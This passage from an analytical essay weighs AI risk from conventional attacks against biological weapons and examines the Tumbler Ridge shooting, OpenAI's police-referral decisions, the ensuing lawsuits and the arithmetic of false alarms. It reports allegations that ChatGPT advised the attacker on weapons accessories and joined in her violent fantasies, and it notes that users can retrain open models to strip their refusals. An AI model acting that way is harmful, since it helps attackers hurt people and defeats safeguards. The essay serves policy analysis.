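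Relying on past harm gives assessors no warning of a new kind of attack. The 11 September attackers combined two familiar tactics, hijacking and suicide terrorism, in a way nobody had done before. In August 2001, an assessor who ranked threats by past deaths would have put that plan near the bottom. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Sunstein describes the same mistake among people on flood plains, who are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood.

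The record also gives weaker support for putting conventional attacks first than it appears to. Guns and bombs have killed many thousands of people, but those deaths show how dangerous the weapons are, not how much AI adds to the danger. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin found limited evidence that AI significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks of any kind.

### Ryan Brobst's case for conventional threats

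In his September 2026 article for Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst asks AI companies to give conventional threats "a similar level of importance" to CBRN threats. He wants them to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons and to review risks by probability as well as magnitude. He also wants them to work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts, and to restrict help with translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts.

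Brobst argues that terrorist attacks often fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and that AI can help attackers with both. In one scenario, militants in Africa capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. They use AI to find a manual and a training video and translate them into their own language, and their next attacks are more successful. Translation software could already do some of this, but Brobst replies that people are more likely to use information when it is easier to get.

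He differs most from Mueller and Stewart on this point. They found 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States in the 12 years after 11 September 2001, with 19 people killed in total. Some of the plotters wanted to topple large buildings or destroy airports but were far from able to do so. Mueller and Stewart see this as a reason to worry less, but plotters who already want to kill on a large scale become more worrying if AI can make up for their incompetence.

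Brobst's claim of "similar" importance is a judgment, since he doesn't calculate expected deaths. AI would have to raise terrorism deaths by about a fifth to match the original forecast for epidemics. Brobst supports his claim with two pairs of attacks, attributing most of the difference in deaths to knowledge, planning and logistics.

#### Boston and Oklahoma City

Brobst compares the Boston bombing, which he says killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. His figure for Boston probably includes police officers who died after the bombing. The Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, weapons manuals and a novel, while the Boston bombers followed instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine. Brobst concludes that better access to information made the Oklahoma City attack much deadlier.

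The Boston Marathon bombers could search the internet of 2013, which held far more information than anyone could easily find in 1995, the year of the Oklahoma City bombing. If access to information had been decisive, the Boston attack should have been the deadlier one. But the Oklahoma City bombers had military training, which gives people supervised practice that a manual can't. They also gathered thousands of pounds of material and used a truck, whereas the Boston bombers carried their devices in backpacks.

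A chatbot might have told the Boston bombers how to build a larger bomb. They would still have needed to buy, store and move the materials without anyone noticing, and sellers and police were probably warier of large purchases after the Oklahoma City bombing. The Oklahoma City bombers' knowledge was useful because they could also get the materials.

#### San Bernardino and Paris

The Paris attacks killed about nine times as many people as the San Bernardino shooting, in large part because there were more attackers. About ten men took part in Paris and killed roughly 13 people each, about twice as many as the couple in San Bernardino, who killed seven each.

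Training and weapons probably explain part of what remains. The Paris attackers had automatic rifles and explosive vests, and several had been with Islamic State in Syria. Gun law can't explain why Paris was deadlier, because French law is much stricter than American law. The Paris attackers needed a criminal supply network to get their rifles, whereas an acquaintance of the San Bernardino couple had bought the couple's rifles from American shops.

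Planning also contributed to the death toll in Paris. Ninety of the victims died in one crowded concert hall, and several teams struck on the same evening. A chatbot could help choose such a target and draw up a timetable, as GAO's tests suggest, but it couldn't recruit eight more people willing to die or train them to act together.

Both comparisons therefore suggest that AI could add most to a group that already has people, weapons and materials but lacks technical knowledge. There is some recent evidence that such groups use it. Bergen reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. The interviews do not show whether AI made the group's attacks deadlier.

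### Counting only what AI adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that assessors should concentrate on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download and run. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises their method in six steps:

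1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An assessor who follows these steps would give low priority to a common kind of attack if AI barely affected it, however many people such attacks killed. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Later that year *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for more rigorous tests, with clear controls and realistic conditions.

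Researchers have since run several such tests. Zhang found that AI helped beginners a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit in the laboratory. There is now some evidence on biological weapons, where before there was almost none, but it doesn't support a single answer.

According to Bergen, Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction, and 15 of them gave information that went beyond what was publicly available. This weakens the claim that chatbots only repeat what anyone can find online, though the test doesn't measure uplift.

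An assessor could complete the first three steps fairly easily for conventional attacks, because these attacks are common and well documented. The fourth step is harder because the tests by GAO and CCDH did not measure uplift. An assessor who treats missing evidence as evidence of no effect will put bombings last only because nobody has run a trial to measure uplift. To avoid this, the assessor could prioritize running the trial even before deciding how much priority to give the attacks.

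### Whether biological assessments are too narrow

Some critics think that even the work on mass-casualty attacks concentrates too much on one scenario, in which an individual uses AI to start a pandemic. Hersman and Nelson call this person the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Hersman once headed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, and Nelson works on biosecurity at a British research institute. They argue that states and terrorist groups get too little attention, as do chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that don't spread between people.

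Their main technical argument is that testing a model on one weapon doesn't show how much it would help with another. Making a nerve agent involves different steps from making a virus, so a model could be poor at helping with one and good at the other. Gupta and colleagues' results support this, since uplift was smallest for the biological scenario and met their standard only for the radiological one.

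They also argue that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a later biological one, so developers who watch only for attempts to cause a pandemic could miss early warnings. This is possible, but they give no example, and Aum Shinrikyo moved in the other direction, from biological agents to nerve gas. Closing the account of someone planning a bombing would be worthwhile even if that person would never attempt a biological attack.

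Some of the criticism is too broad. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns teams, not lone beginners, and Gupta and colleagues tested all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Righetti, whose study centres on a lone attacker, calls the scenario "just one narrow AI biological misuse pathway" and wants separate analyses of the others. It is fairer to complain that few such analyses exist. Hersman and Nelson think companies can't produce these analyses alone because they lack classified intelligence about states and terrorist groups, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and users.

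Lone attackers are still worth studying. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the danger depends on whom the tools help most, and that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources. A state weapons programme already has scientists and laboratories, so AI may change its chance of success less. But a state or large group starts with a much better chance, and even a small improvement could add more expected deaths than a large improvement for someone who will almost certainly fail.

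### Where the rules agree and where they conflict

The table applies the four rules to five kinds of help a model might give. "High" and "low" are the priorities an assessor following each rule would probably assign.

| Help from a model | Expected deaths | Catastrophes first | Past harm first | Only what AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a contagious virus, after a trial has shown large uplift | High | High | Low: no such attack yet | High |
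| Solving a technical problem for a would-be bomber | Possibly high, since bombings are common | Low | High | Unknown: no trial |
| Telling a would-be gunman when a public building opens | Low | Low | High: shootings kill many people | Low |
| Planning a radiological attack | Low, if few would die | Low | Low: no attack on record | High: uplift in one study |
| Planning a small chemical release | Low | Low, unless it could lead to a much larger one | Low: few deaths so far | Low: no material uplift in the same study |

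The rules differ least on the small chemical release. The virus would rank high under all of them only after someone had used AI to cause an epidemic, which is too late for a precaution. An assessor who puts past harm first would therefore need an exception for attacks that are too harmful to allow even once.

The bomber and the gunman show why "conventional threats" may be too broad a category for Brobst's purpose. The answer to the gunman's question is easy to find and adds almost nothing, so an assessor would have reason to give the question high priority only if past harm were the sole test. The case for prioritizing the bomber's question is much stronger, because bombings kill many people, technical mistakes often make them fail, and a chatbot might correct those mistakes. Only an assessor who puts catastrophes first could confidently set that risk aside without testing it.

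## How safeguards are divided between the two kinds of attack

The priority a risk deserves also depends on what a safeguard against it would achieve and cost. In the invented example, AI adds 1,000 deaths a year through mass-casualty attacks and 99 through conventional ones. If one more biological filter would prevent 3% of the mass-casualty deaths, and a better system for spotting people who plan shootings would prevent 40% of the conventional ones, the filter would save 30 lives a year and the detection system about 40. If they cost the same, the detection system should come first, even though it addresses the smaller risk.

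Safeguards can lead chatbots to refuse lawful requests, staff to read private conversations and police to visit innocent people. But a company that warns the police about a planned shooting may prevent it even if its chatbot gave the planner no useful help. Counting only the deaths that AI is expected to add can therefore understate the value of detecting would-be attackers, especially those who could easily carry out an attack without AI.

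### Filters for biology, bans and police referrals for violence

The same rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) covers both kinds of attack. It forbids developing, procuring or using weapons, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE". But developers enforce such rules differently for the two kinds of attack.

For biological and chemical risks, developers add dedicated filters to their most capable models. These separate programs check requests and answers for dangerous content and can block a reply before the user sees it. A filter broad enough to stop an attacker will also stop some biologists, so a developer may give vetted researchers a less restricted version. Specialists also test these models before release, and bad results can delay the launch.

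Protection against conventional violence relies more on the model's training and on company action on individual users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes both. The company trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics or planning help that could meaningfully enable violence, but to discuss violence for purposes such as history, news and prevention. Automated systems flag worrying accounts, and trained staff read the conversations in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

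A biological filter can work without information about the user because it only has to detect dangerous answers. Reviewers deciding whether to refer someone to the police have to judge whether that person is likely to act.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un a juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), people suing the company say two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

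OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, saying it had found no credible and imminent planning of serious physical harm. It also argued that overreacting can distress a young person and their family, for example if officers arrive unannounced, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account.

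Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, so a warning from OpenAI might have led only to another visit, or it might have given officers a reason to take the earlier ones more seriously. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that the attacker's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025. If so, police would not have learned from the conversations which building to protect, but they could still have asked about her access to guns.

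Whether ChatGPT made the attack more likely or more deadly is a separate question. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes claims that the chatbot gave the attacker advice about weapons accessories and took part in violent fantasies. If true, the advice could have affected *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the fantasies could have affected *A*, the number of people who attempt violence.

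ChatGPT may not have been her only influence. *Roommates agree to supervise alleged B.C. mass shooting co-conspirator if released* (Charlebois, 2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged an alleged co-conspirator who exchanged nearly 74,000 texts with her. The accused has pleaded not guilty, and defence lawyers say the government has misinterpreted the texts. The trial is due in December 2027. If the prosecution is right, it will be even harder to isolate the chatbot's contribution.

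### What OpenAI and Canada have done since

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. The Logic reported that the ministers threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices quickly.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), replied in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had already relaxed its criteria for police referrals. Reviewers could now judge a risk to be imminent even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. He also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. He said OpenAI had begun refining the criteria "several months ago", but the company did not answer a question from Global News about exactly when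 the changes took effect.

The new rule might have covered Tumbler Ridge, but OpenAI still decides what counts as imminent and credible. To judge whether it has set that threshold well, outsiders would need to know how many accounts it refers to the police and how many of those referrals lead them to a real plot.

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that Canada's AI Safety Institute was then assessing OpenAI's safety protocols. In September the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*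 (2026).

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal data to generate its responses, and has ordered OpenAI to produce records. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

### The lawsuits in California

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, brought by victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the province. According to their lawyers, the families sued in California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for 30 new suits in September, saying the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

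The province wants changes to ChatGPT and money for the emergency response and a new school. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that the province also disputes OpenAI's privacy defence. The company's privacy policy already allowed, but did not require, it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern its police, schools, gun rules and mental health care (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it added that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply. It also denied having the duty California places on psychotherapists to protect others when a patient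 makes a credible threat. OpenAI knows most users only through what they type, while a therapist knows a patient personally and can ask questions before deciding. However, OpenAI had read enough in this case to ban the account.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed the company to withhold one person's name and instructions for making weapons. She set 8 December for filing the complaints without their other redactions. OpenAI had argued that disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally asked the court for secrecy.

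The judge wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems (Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). The logs should let outsiders check the claims about what ChatGPT told her.

### Why violent intent is hard to recognise

Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help making a pathogen more dangerous, but millions have lawful reasons to ask about guns. Hunters maintain rifles, novelists write about murders, and students write about past shootings. Someone who asks when a canteen is busiest could simply want to avoid the crowd.

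Each question a gunman asks may be harmless by itself, so a system has to look for a pattern over days or weeks. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to do this. But finding such patterns means analysing more of each user's private life, and a patient attacker may never write down what he intends.

In its complaint, British Columbia challenges the way OpenAI resolves these doubts. According to Tom's Hardware, the province objects that OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". That assumption is sensible for nearly everyone who asks about guns, but it becomes dangerous if the model still applies it after a user has repeatedly described killing people.

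Some requests about conventional weapons, such as how to get around a background check or illegally modify a gun, are easier to filter because there are few lawful reasons to make them. A developer could block these much as it blocks requests about dangerous biology, without deciding whether the user plans to kill anyone.

### An illustrative calculation of false alarms

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. An automated detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Staff review each flagged account and refer 90% of the real planners and 1% of the innocent people to the police.

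| | People planning violence | Everyone else | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Accounts the detector flags | About 1,190 | About 1.2 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Accounts staff refer to the police | About 1,070 | About 12,000 | About 1 in 12 |

The detector misses only 12 planners, but about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags are innocent. Innocent users so outnumber planners that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. For half of the flagged people to be planners, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million, a thousandth of the assumed rate.

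Human review helps a great deal. At ten minutes per account, checking 1.2 million accounts would take 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. A large company could afford that, but its staff would be reading the private conversations of 1.2 million people who had planned no attack. Some of those people would be in distress and might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew.

Even after review, the police would receive the names of about 11 innocent people for every planner. Whether that is acceptable depends on what officers do with the names. A discreet check of existing records would usually do little harm, but an armed visit to a frightened teenager could get someone hurt.

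Information from other sources would help the police find the planners on the list. Suppose they already have concerns about 30% of the planners but only 1% of the innocent people. Officers who started with those names would find about 320 planners among 440 people. Van Rootselaar might have been on such a shortlist, because the police already knew her. But the shortlist would miss the 70% of planners the police had no concerns about.

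Specialists who assess threats of violence combine information in much the same way. Several of them told Mother Jones that cases involving chatbots are increasing and that chatbots can speed up violent thinking and planning. One cautioned that such cases don't prove the technology alone causes violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences. A chat log shows only part of a person's life, so companies have reason to involve these specialists in unclear cases before calling the police.

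A legal duty to warn could push companies to report too many people. If courts punished companies for every attacker they failed to report but never for a needless report, a cautious company might send the police all 1.2 million names, which would make the real planners much harder to find. A workable duty would need a standard for when to report, and it would need to protect companies that reasonably decide not to.

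### Whether biology filters have the same problem

The detector's flags would be less reliable for biological weapons, because even fewer people want to make them. If ten of the 1.2 billion users did, it would probably flag all ten, along with 1.2 million others, so only about one in 120,000 flagged users would want to make such a weapon.

Most users never ask about anything close to what a biology filter covers, so its false alarms would fall mainly on researchers, doctors and students. If two million users worked on related subjects, wrongly blocking 1% of them would affect 20,000 people.

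These mistakes usually do much less harm than a mistaken police referral. If the filter blocks a researcher's question, the researcher loses some time and may be able to apply for wider access. Anthropic could therefore block the scientist with suspected military links without being certain of the purpose, though that level of doubt would be a poor basis for calling the police. The harm still adds up if filters delay work on vaccines or treatments, which is a reason to make filters more precise.

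A company can make reports on a very large scale when it can identify the material reliably, as in child protection. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US national centre for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. Software can match known abuse images against a database, but it can't identify a plan for a shooting that way.

### Investigations and proposed laws in the United States

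Florida has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT and filed a civil suit. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that lawyers for the Florida State University suspect have asked for evidence from both. His trial is due to start in June 2027. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that state attorneys general filed eight other lawsuits on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

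On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors sent letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to make an untraceable gun. If a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user can't undo by calling the conversation fiction. They also want people to review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams.

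Requiring both signs before the crisis protocol starts is a good way to limit false alarms, since most gun owners show no violent intent and most angry users never mention guns. Some novelists would still trigger the protocol, but an unwanted helpline number would do them little harm. The prosecutors' cases include suicides as well as a mass shooting, so their proposals might save lives even if chatbots add little to attacks on other people.

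The prosecutors also complain that no policy requires OpenAI to alert the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks. They disagree about how much discretion the company should have, and a clear written standard would help even if it did not require a report every time.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's tests of chatbots, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee. MeriTalk reports that she plans to hold one of the committee's first hearings in the new Congress on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. The annual assessments proposed in the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, the bill Heath describes, could improve the evidence on conventional attacks. But they might overlook attackers like Van Rootselaar, whose motive remains unclear.

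### Models that anyone can download

All of these safeguards work best on hosted services, where the company runs the model and can see how people use it. The developer of an open model can't read conversations, ban users or warn the police. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain their copies to remove the refusals.

Open models probably weaken protection against conventional attacks sooner than protection against biological ones. Much of the planning for a shooting requires only ordinary information, so an older or less capable model may be enough. Replacing a rare biological expert would take a far more capable model, so filters on leading hosted services can delay attackers for as long as open models lag behind.

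Some protections work no matter which AI model an attacker uses. A DNA seller that screens its orders can turn away a customer who planned an attack with an open model, and a background check can stop some dangerous people from buying a gun.
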